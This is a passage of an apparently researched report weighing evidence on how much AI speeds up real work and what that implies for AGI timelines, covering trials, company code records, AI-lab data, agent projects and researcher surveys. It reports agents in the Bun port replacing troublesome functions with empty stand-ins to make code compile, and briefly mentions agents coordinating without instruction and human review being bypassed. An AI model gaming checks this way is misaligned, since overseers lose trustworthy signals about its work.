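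AI also reduced the difference between the departments. Without it, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With it, the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. This fits Garicano's model, which suggests that AI might reduce the need to divide knowledge among specialists. Managers at Procter & Gamble had complained that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet. AI can avoid this kind of organisational difficulty without learning to handle it, because the employee no longer needs the meeting.

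The participants had worked at Procter & Gamble for more than ten years on average and could supply the company's own knowledge, while the AI could contribute general knowledge of marketing or product design. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the AI knew much about the company. The task also left out most of what makes organisations difficult. Most of the paired colleagues barely knew each other, and they worked together for a day on early ideas. They didn't have to get a budget approved, change the design after a factory objected, or persuade a department that would lose from the plan.

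AI helped people produce ideas more than it helped them choose among them. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, but pairs with AI did so only about 37% of the time. The final proposals from pairs with AI were still better, because they had better ideas to choose from. Some participants may not have asked the AI which idea to choose, so the result is better evidence about people's judgement when they work with AI than about the AI's own judgement.

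### Why helping people is different from replacing them

All these experiments measure how much AI helps a person, so the objection to coding uplift also applies to them. A large gain doesn't show that AI could do the job alone, because the person can supply whatever the AI lacks, often without anyone noticing. For example, an employee might use tacit knowledge to reject an AI's suggestion that the factory couldn't make, but the experiment would record only that a good proposal took less time.

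Conversely, small gains can lead forecasters to underestimate later ones. In METR's first trial, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it. If AI became reliable enough to work unsupervised, most of that time would no longer matter, and the uplift could rise quickly even if the AI had improved only gradually.

The experiments are also too short for long-term learning to matter much. People in the support study improved over several months, but the researchers did not test whether an AI could join a team, remember what its colleagues taught it and become as useful as an experienced employee. Patel finds this ability missing in AI, and measuring it would require following the AI instead of the people it assists.

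These results also become outdated quickly. METR published its first trial in July 2025, and the study that produced a different result began a month later. The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2025, about four years after the rollout. AI's time horizon on software tasks has grown more than tenfold since METR ran its first trial.

Research on newer tools doesn't yet give a simple answer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026, but it observes developers at work rather than assigning the tools at random. A November 2026 review by Wittig and Mailach, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures related to developers' productivity. A typical study used only five, so two studies can disagree because they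 measured different things. Wittig and Mailach conclude that coding assistants can help, but that the evidence supports no simple rule for all settings.

To improve its trials, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more developers would agree to work without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even more of the keenest AI users might then refuse to take part.

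## What records of AI use in companies show

Trials like METR's follow a few dozen people through tasks they picked themselves. Company records cover whole workforces over several years, including later steps such as code review and release. Researchers can use these records to find out how much of a gain on individual tasks carries through to the organisation's output. But companies rarely choose at random who gets AI, so cause and effect are harder to establish.

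### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate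 is that AI raised output by 46%, which is about half of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. The other half is a trend shared by the whole company, and AI may have contributed to that too. Two other statistical methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The effect did seem to grow. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and doubled only after about nine months. A trial lasting a few weeks would have found little more than the 12%, so differences in length may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Over the nine months, developers were learning to use the tools, but the AI models were also improving, and the data can't separate the two. When He and colleagues tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

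The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not appear to have met their numerical target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers evidently produced more code, but nobody measured its value.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviews also became more superficial, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

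So review was a bottleneck, and the company relieved it mainly by letting work bypass review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code that is hard to maintain would take longer to cause problems.

The software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code at all, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). In the paper's survey, developers who used AI reviewers found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace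 was typically 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

Managers could remove much of this friction within months by changing a rule, which matters for timelines. Whether they were right to do so depends on how capable AI is at reviewing code.

### From code to software that people use

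Merged code needs further work before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many recent developers who appear not to use AI use it privately.

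The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table gives the estimated activity of a developer who adopted all three, relative to one who adopted none.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Activity with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
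| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, the stages where people still have to review, combine and launch what AI has written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. In the notation of *GATE*, that is a ρ of −3, much lower than the model's default of −0.65. If this elasticity held for all tasks, automating 90% of them could multiply output by at most 2.2, compared with 35 at the default.

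That comparison is rough, because the estimate concerns successive stages of making software and *GATE* averages over every task in the economy. The estimate also depends on what the researchers counted. Lines of code exaggerate the gain at the start, since AI often writes long-winded code. The later measures may understate it, because they count projects and releases regardless of how many faults a developer fixes in a project or how many improvements a release contains. If releases have become bigger, the true loss between stages is smaller than estimated and the elasticity is higher.

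Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and among Chrome browser extensions, but hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for free software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

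A bottleneck in review can't explain this, because these apps had already been released. Many of the additional apps may add to the output figures without adding much value, because AI makes it cheap to build apps that nobody would have paid a programmer to write. But people may also take more than three months to discover a good app, and they have limited time for apps however many there are. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

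App store data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, however useful it is. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools.

### More agents, but no wider effect on profits

For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations in May and June. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year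 before.

A yes-or-no question about profit misses changes in the size of the gain. An organisation whose gain grew from 0.5% of profit to 4% would give the same answer in both years. However, the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, so large gains haven't become more common either. Respondents may also be wrong about their own productivity and their employer's profits. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

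Slow adoption explains at least part of the result. Most large organisations still weren't scaling agents, and many of those that were had started within the past year. Among the 6% with large gains, nearly three quarters had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the history of computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised. But that 6% is 92 respondents, successful organisations may find it easier to reorganise, and McKinsey sells advice on such changes.

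Cost may also matter. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. With costs rising like this, a firm can get more work done without making more profit.

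The survey is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because slow adoption could keep profits flat however capable AI is. Records from the companies that build AI are more direct evidence.

### What AI companies record about their own work

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in public, so outsiders can examine the engineers' output. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then used the median estimates to total the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only about two days out of 101, and it stayed at 1% or below for the rest of 2025.

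The AI judges agreed well on which pull requests were larger but not on how long they would take. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Even perfect estimates would give only an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. On three quarters of days, the work still came to less than 12 hours. The estimates leave out meetings and waiting for reviews, which may have filled many of those days.

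Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and human review had become the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

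An AI's share of the code is a poor measure of its contribution. Claude's share can approach 100% while engineers remain indispensable because they decide what to build and reject half of what Claude writes. An eightfold increase in code also represents much less than an eightfold increase in progress. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, such an increase implies coding agents alone made an Anthropic researcher somewhat more than twice as productive.

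In September, Anthropic introduced an index that is closer to what forecasters want to know. It rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

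The rise is strikingly fast, even if the level is wrong. But according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Slack messages may leave out the conversation in which a researcher worked out what to ask for. Supervision can also mean anything from glancing at a finished experiment to catching a fatal mistake in it, and only the first could be dispensed with.

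A study of Anthropic's workforce, whose four authors include two of the company's economists, drew on internal data and 17 interviews. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that engineers were making about five times as many commits as six months earlier, and that one described facing "an army of Claudes" that all needed attention. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

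The 80% suggests that people's attention is now scarcer than agents' time, and that output could rise a good deal if agents needed people less often. It doesn't mean that four fifths of Anthropic's potential output is lost, because an idle agent costs little and an engineer with ten agents will keep most of them waiting.

OpenAI's evidence is similar. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. An automated coder (AC) could not rely on that much help. OpenAI doesn't expect to build a fully automated researcher until March 2028.

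Ramez Naam is more sceptical and thinks OpenAI's results on its real research tasks were flat in 2026, even though benchmark scores kept rising. If he is right, this is some of the most direct evidence that AI is improving more slowly at messy work than on tests. But the success rate could also have stayed flat because researchers gave AI harder tasks as it improved. OpenAI would have to run new models on the old tasks to rule that out.

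### How much faster Anthropic is moving

AI progress is the output that matters most for AGI dates, and estimates of its speed-up at Anthropic rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, without claiming a doubling. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Data on released models alone were also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 times includes models that Anthropic has not released, which make a lasting acceleration more likely.

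METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, with access to internal data and staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

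Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a wide overall range, from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It adds that 1.9 may be too high because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as well as because of the reliance on well-specified tests. In his reply, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He also promised that the company would publish its own analysis (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

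Employees gave much higher figures. Those who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately.

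Even if the engineers were right, a twelvefold gain for each person could easily become a twofold gain for the company, because experiments also need chips. On Kwa's assumptions, 12 times as much labour with the same computing power yields between 1.3 and 2.4 times as much progress in software. The estimates of 12 and 1.9 are only loosely comparable, since employees compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR compared Anthropic with its own pace before October 2025. Still, limited computing power could explain the gap between them, so the gap isn't by itself evidence that meetings, approvals or unwritten knowledge slowed progress.

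### Telling the obstacles apart

If an agent at Anthropic stops to wait for an engineer, the session log would look much the same whatever the reason, and so would the statistics on output and profit. The agent may have made a mistake that it can't find, which would mean it lacks a capability. It may need a fact that only the engineer knows, or approval that a company rule requires. Or it may have been ready to continue, but the engineer had asked it to check in out of habit.

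A few of the records do narrow down the possible causes of delay. Anthropic's security monitor checks every action its agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, so automatic blocking can't be what slows the agents down. That figure doesn't measure how long they wait for a person.

The comparison of old and new code by He and colleagues is more informative. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Slow adoption by the company as a whole can't easily explain the difference, because both kinds of code belonged to the same company, with the same budget for AI and the same target. Tacit knowledge should matter most in old code, which is full of decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which AI may handle better,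 and developers may have chosen to use AI less on old code.

By changing one thing at a time, companies could tell more clearly whether missing capabilities or organisational friction limits their use of AI. If a new model needs less help on the same kinds of task under the same rules, the old model lacked a capability. If the same model gets more done after a manager drops an approval step, without a drop in quality, the step was organisational friction. AI companies already log what their agents do, so they would mainly need to add a short note each time a person steps in, recording whether the person supplied a correction, a fact or a permission.

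## What agents have done on large projects

Records of a few large projects are detailed enough to show when and why a person had to step in. These projects are the most direct test of whether AI can do long work with many parts.

### A million lines of code in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Bun, which Sumner created, runs and packages JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust prevents most such mistakes automatically. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

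He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, about 50 agent workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections.

Success was unusually easy to check. Bun's existing test suite was written in a third language, so it worked on both versions, and a full run made more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year, or about 750 working days in total. By that estimate, one engineer with AI was nearly 70 times as fast. That figure overstates the AI's value, because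 he says the team would never have spent a year on the translation.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the code undid one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

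The port broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests missed the error, but real projects hit the limit. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that version in his own copy of Claude Code. As of July, however, Bun itself had released the Rust version only through a test channel.

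A faithful translation keeps old decisions without anyone having to understand them, so the Bun port doesn't show that agents can recover the tacit knowledge behind old code. An agent redesigning Bun would have needed to know which odd lines mattered.

### Greenblatt's demonstrations

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes trying AI on two software projects that he thought would each take one person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to aim for and how to measure it, then left the AI mostly alone. It completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

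The code was low quality, and Greenblatt had to remind the AI of its priorities, tell it to keep going and ask it to tidy up. He doesn't say what the projects cost. He also hasn't disclosed what they were, so outsiders can't check his estimates of their size.

Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can write its own tests and then improve its work against them for a very long time. Mistakes matter less because the tests keep exposing them. Checkable tasks are also easier to train on, but he suspects this is the smaller advantage. He sees a large gap in performance between tasks that AI can check while it works and tasks that only its developers can readily check. The gap between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller.

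In March he estimated that AI had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, assuming a budget close to what a person would cost. That was around 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times as long. He thought the horizon at 90% success was much shorter, and expected it to still be hours or days at the end of 2026.

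By contrast, Redwood Research's post puts the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's figure. That horizon would then be 40 to 60 times shorter than the one for the software tasks that are easiest to check, a gap of nearly six doublings. At four months per doubling, ordinary company work would lag by about two years. The lag could be longer, because Greenblatt thinks AI's taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to do tasks.

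He also asked the AI to improve something that experts had already optimised well, a research problem with an easily checked result. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. The AI was bad at finding ideas and deciding which deserved its time, and it spent most of its effort on small adjustments. It did better on fairly straightforward safety research, where it could complete work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Poor judgement was the main obstacle in the safety work, and he often compensated by having the AI work more thoroughly than a person would.

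### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on work that no program can score. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked it to write a publishable paper on each. One question was whether changes to a model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed.

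The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions graded the agents' two papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

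The agents handled the engineering well. Without help, they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' research went wrong early. Their first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but they discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Its grader called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

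AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a better idea. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in similar ways, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceived the study, are known for doubting that AI research will soon escape human control. Both are reasons for caution, though the reviews identify specific errors. In an earlier project by the same group, an agent successfully built and released an iPhone app.

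### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Running a shop requires gathering information from suppliers, customers and staff, some of whom want things that are bad for the shop. Claude's shop lost money at first, partly because Anthropic employees talked Claude into selling them metal cubes below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which Claude ran a shop, this time with newer models and better tools, including an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, perhaps because it ran on the same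 model as the shopkeeper. People still had to stock the shelves and get the agents out of bad deals. For example, the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices, and hired and managed the staff. It predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

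Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop run by the AI agent Luna was down $62,000 after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) gives slightly better figures. After five months, just over $60,000 was left, and the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent a similar amount on AI. However, there was no human manager to compare Luna with, rent alone comes to $37,500 over five months, and many new shops lose money at first.

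Luna's management failures are more informative than the loss. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for its own rules. Luna then recommended firing the employee, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna also approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

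Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its office came from training Claude to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. If that also explains Luna's leniency, developers might correct it fairly quickly. A tendency to forget policies over several months looks harder to fix, and resembles the inability to learn on the job that Patel complains about.

These agents struggled mostly when dealing with people. In a 2026 incident, large groups of agents coordinated with one another without being told to.

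### What separates success from failure

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the accounts above.

| Project | Ease of checking during the work | Written specification | Need for unwritten knowledge | Need for judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Very high | Nearly complete, in the old code | Low | Low for the agents, higher for Sumner | Success, with 19 known faults |
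| Greenblatt's software projects | High | Goals and measures | Probably low | Moderate | Months of useful work, poor code |
| Greenblatt's research problem | High | Clear goal | Moderate | High | About a week of progress |
| Two research papers | Low | A question and some rules | High | High | Both rejected |
| San Francisco shop | Low for most decisions | A goal and Luna's own policies | High | High | Loss, with repeated human help |

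Ease of checking best distinguishes the cases, provided that it means fast, specific feedback and the chance to try again, not just a clear final score. A compiler error identifies the faulty line within minutes, and the agent can retry as often as needed. The shop's bank balance is a clear score, but it changes slowly and doesn't show Luna which decision was wrong or what would have happened at other prices.

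Differences between AI models don't explain the contrast well. Sumner used an early version of Fable 5, and Luna was running on Fable 5 in July when, according to News Anyway, it recorded "no issue" after an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

A good written specification also helps, and its effect can't be fully separated from that of easy checking in these cases. But written rules were not enough on their own. Luna forgot a policy it had written itself, and both research papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. A program could have counted the pages and sent the papers back, much as Bun's tests kept faulty code from being merged. Ordinary software that enforces the rules may therefore be enough to prevent some failures on vague projects, and the need for it would delay AGI very little.

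A lack of unwritten knowledge explains less of these failures than one might expect. Knowing San Francisco shoppers might have helped Luna choose better stock, but it wouldn't have stopped Luna from approving every request for a day off. The research agents knew enough about their field to start with sensible ideas, but they lacked a researcher's sense of when an experiment is too weak to support a conclusion. That sense is partly tacit, but it is a general skill that an expert takes from one job to the next.

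Greenblatt's research problem is an exception to the pattern, because the AI made little progress even though it could check its results. When results are easy to check, the length of a project no longer seems to be an obstacle, but the AI still needs good ideas. Later models may be better at finding them. In November, thezvi reported a rush of AI proofs, including work in a field where new ideas matter and results can often be checked.

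This suggests that, among the gaps Lifland lists, AI has made a lot of progress on month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and tests, and less on working from a vague description without tests. The Bun port also splits easily into small pieces, so it is little evidence of how AI would do on long projects that one person or agent has to understand as a whole.

### How much striking cases can mislead

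Sumner had planned to spend a week finding out whether the port was possible. If it had failed, he could have dropped it, and few people outside the company would have heard. Anthropic reports that individual developers there also moved ten other code packages to new languages or systems within a month. But calculating the success rate would also require the number of abandoned attempts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting successes because it sells the model that did the work.

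Failures can also attract attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. An AI manager's forgetfulness is more newsworthy than its ordering candles on time, so the coverage may leave out much competent routine work.

Kirgis and colleagues guarded against this kind of selection by choosing the questions and graders before they knew the results. But their sample was only two attempts. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, both attempts would still fail a quarter of the time.

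The contrast between the cases could even come from selective reporting, if AI companies publicise successes on checkable work and sceptics look for failures on other work. Greenblatt's tests are some evidence against this, because one person tried similar tools on both kinds of work and found much the same contrast.

One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do a software project that would take people years, but it can't show how often AI would succeed without Sumner. That rate matters for an automated coder (AC), because a company without engineers would have nobody to notice when agents filled the code with empty functions.

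## What surveys and forecasters' judgements show

People can also judge how much organisations, unwritten knowledge and hard tasks will delay AGI without putting them into a formula. Surveys collect such judgements from many researchers, but changing the wording of a question can move the resulting date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption,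 and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw answers too, so the averaging didn't create it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a similar gap in the next round of the survey, which came out in September 2026.

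| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast 2023, 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Combined forecast 2023, 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer 2023, years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer 2023, chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Combined forecast December 2024, 50% chance | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines did every task better than people, including finding the right colleague and learning how a workplace runs, they could presumably do every job. The answers would make sense if respondents took a "task" to be a self-contained piece of work, and an "occupation" to include the colleagues, permissions and unwritten knowledge around it. This reading is close to Narayanan's suggestion that jobs aren't just bundles of tasks.

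Some evidence counts against this reading. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. If organisational obstacles were the main worry, many respondents should have named management, but it came fourth, with 49 answers, behind computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). This isn't decisive, since doctors also work in complicated organisations, and respondents had just answered a question about automating AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own profession.

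The size of the gap is a better reason for doubt. Machines that did every task better than people would also be better at AI research, including research on whatever still kept them from doing whole jobs. An organisational obstacle would have to persist despite about 70 years of this research.

Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Although both questions measure the same belief, the 50% point for automating every task was 17 years away in answers to the first and 34 years away in answers to the second.

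Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about four jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think of robots. Some respondents may also have counted adoption despite the instructions. None of these explanations involves organisations or tacit knowledge.

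Adamczewski also found that opinion on occupations was polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the chance of full automation near zero and another put it near certainty, so the 2116 date reflects the balance between two camps more than the view of a typical researcher. He treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Six of the seven articles he found that cited the survey's dates gave only the one for tasks. Pooling at least prevents people from choosing the date they prefer, but the pooled dates are still partly wrong if one of the questions misled respondents.

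The 69-year gap seems to reflect mostly inconsistency in the answers. Some respondents may well have had organisational obstacles in mind, but these answers don't show how large those obstacles are, so the gap is not an estimate of their size.

The newer survey also found no explanation for the gap, though it had shrunk to 56 years. The 1,580 answers date from December 2024, before most of the progress in agents, and only about 10% of the people invited replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thought the sample probably contained too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

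A poll from October 2026 is more recent but much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is an easier standard than matching top experts. About 22% thought such AI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares total about 118%, so at least 19 respondents must have thought both that AGI would take a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. A person can hold both views by expecting the breakthrough soon, much as Kokotajlo does with continual learning.

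### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same kind of question more carefully. Its members include AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026.

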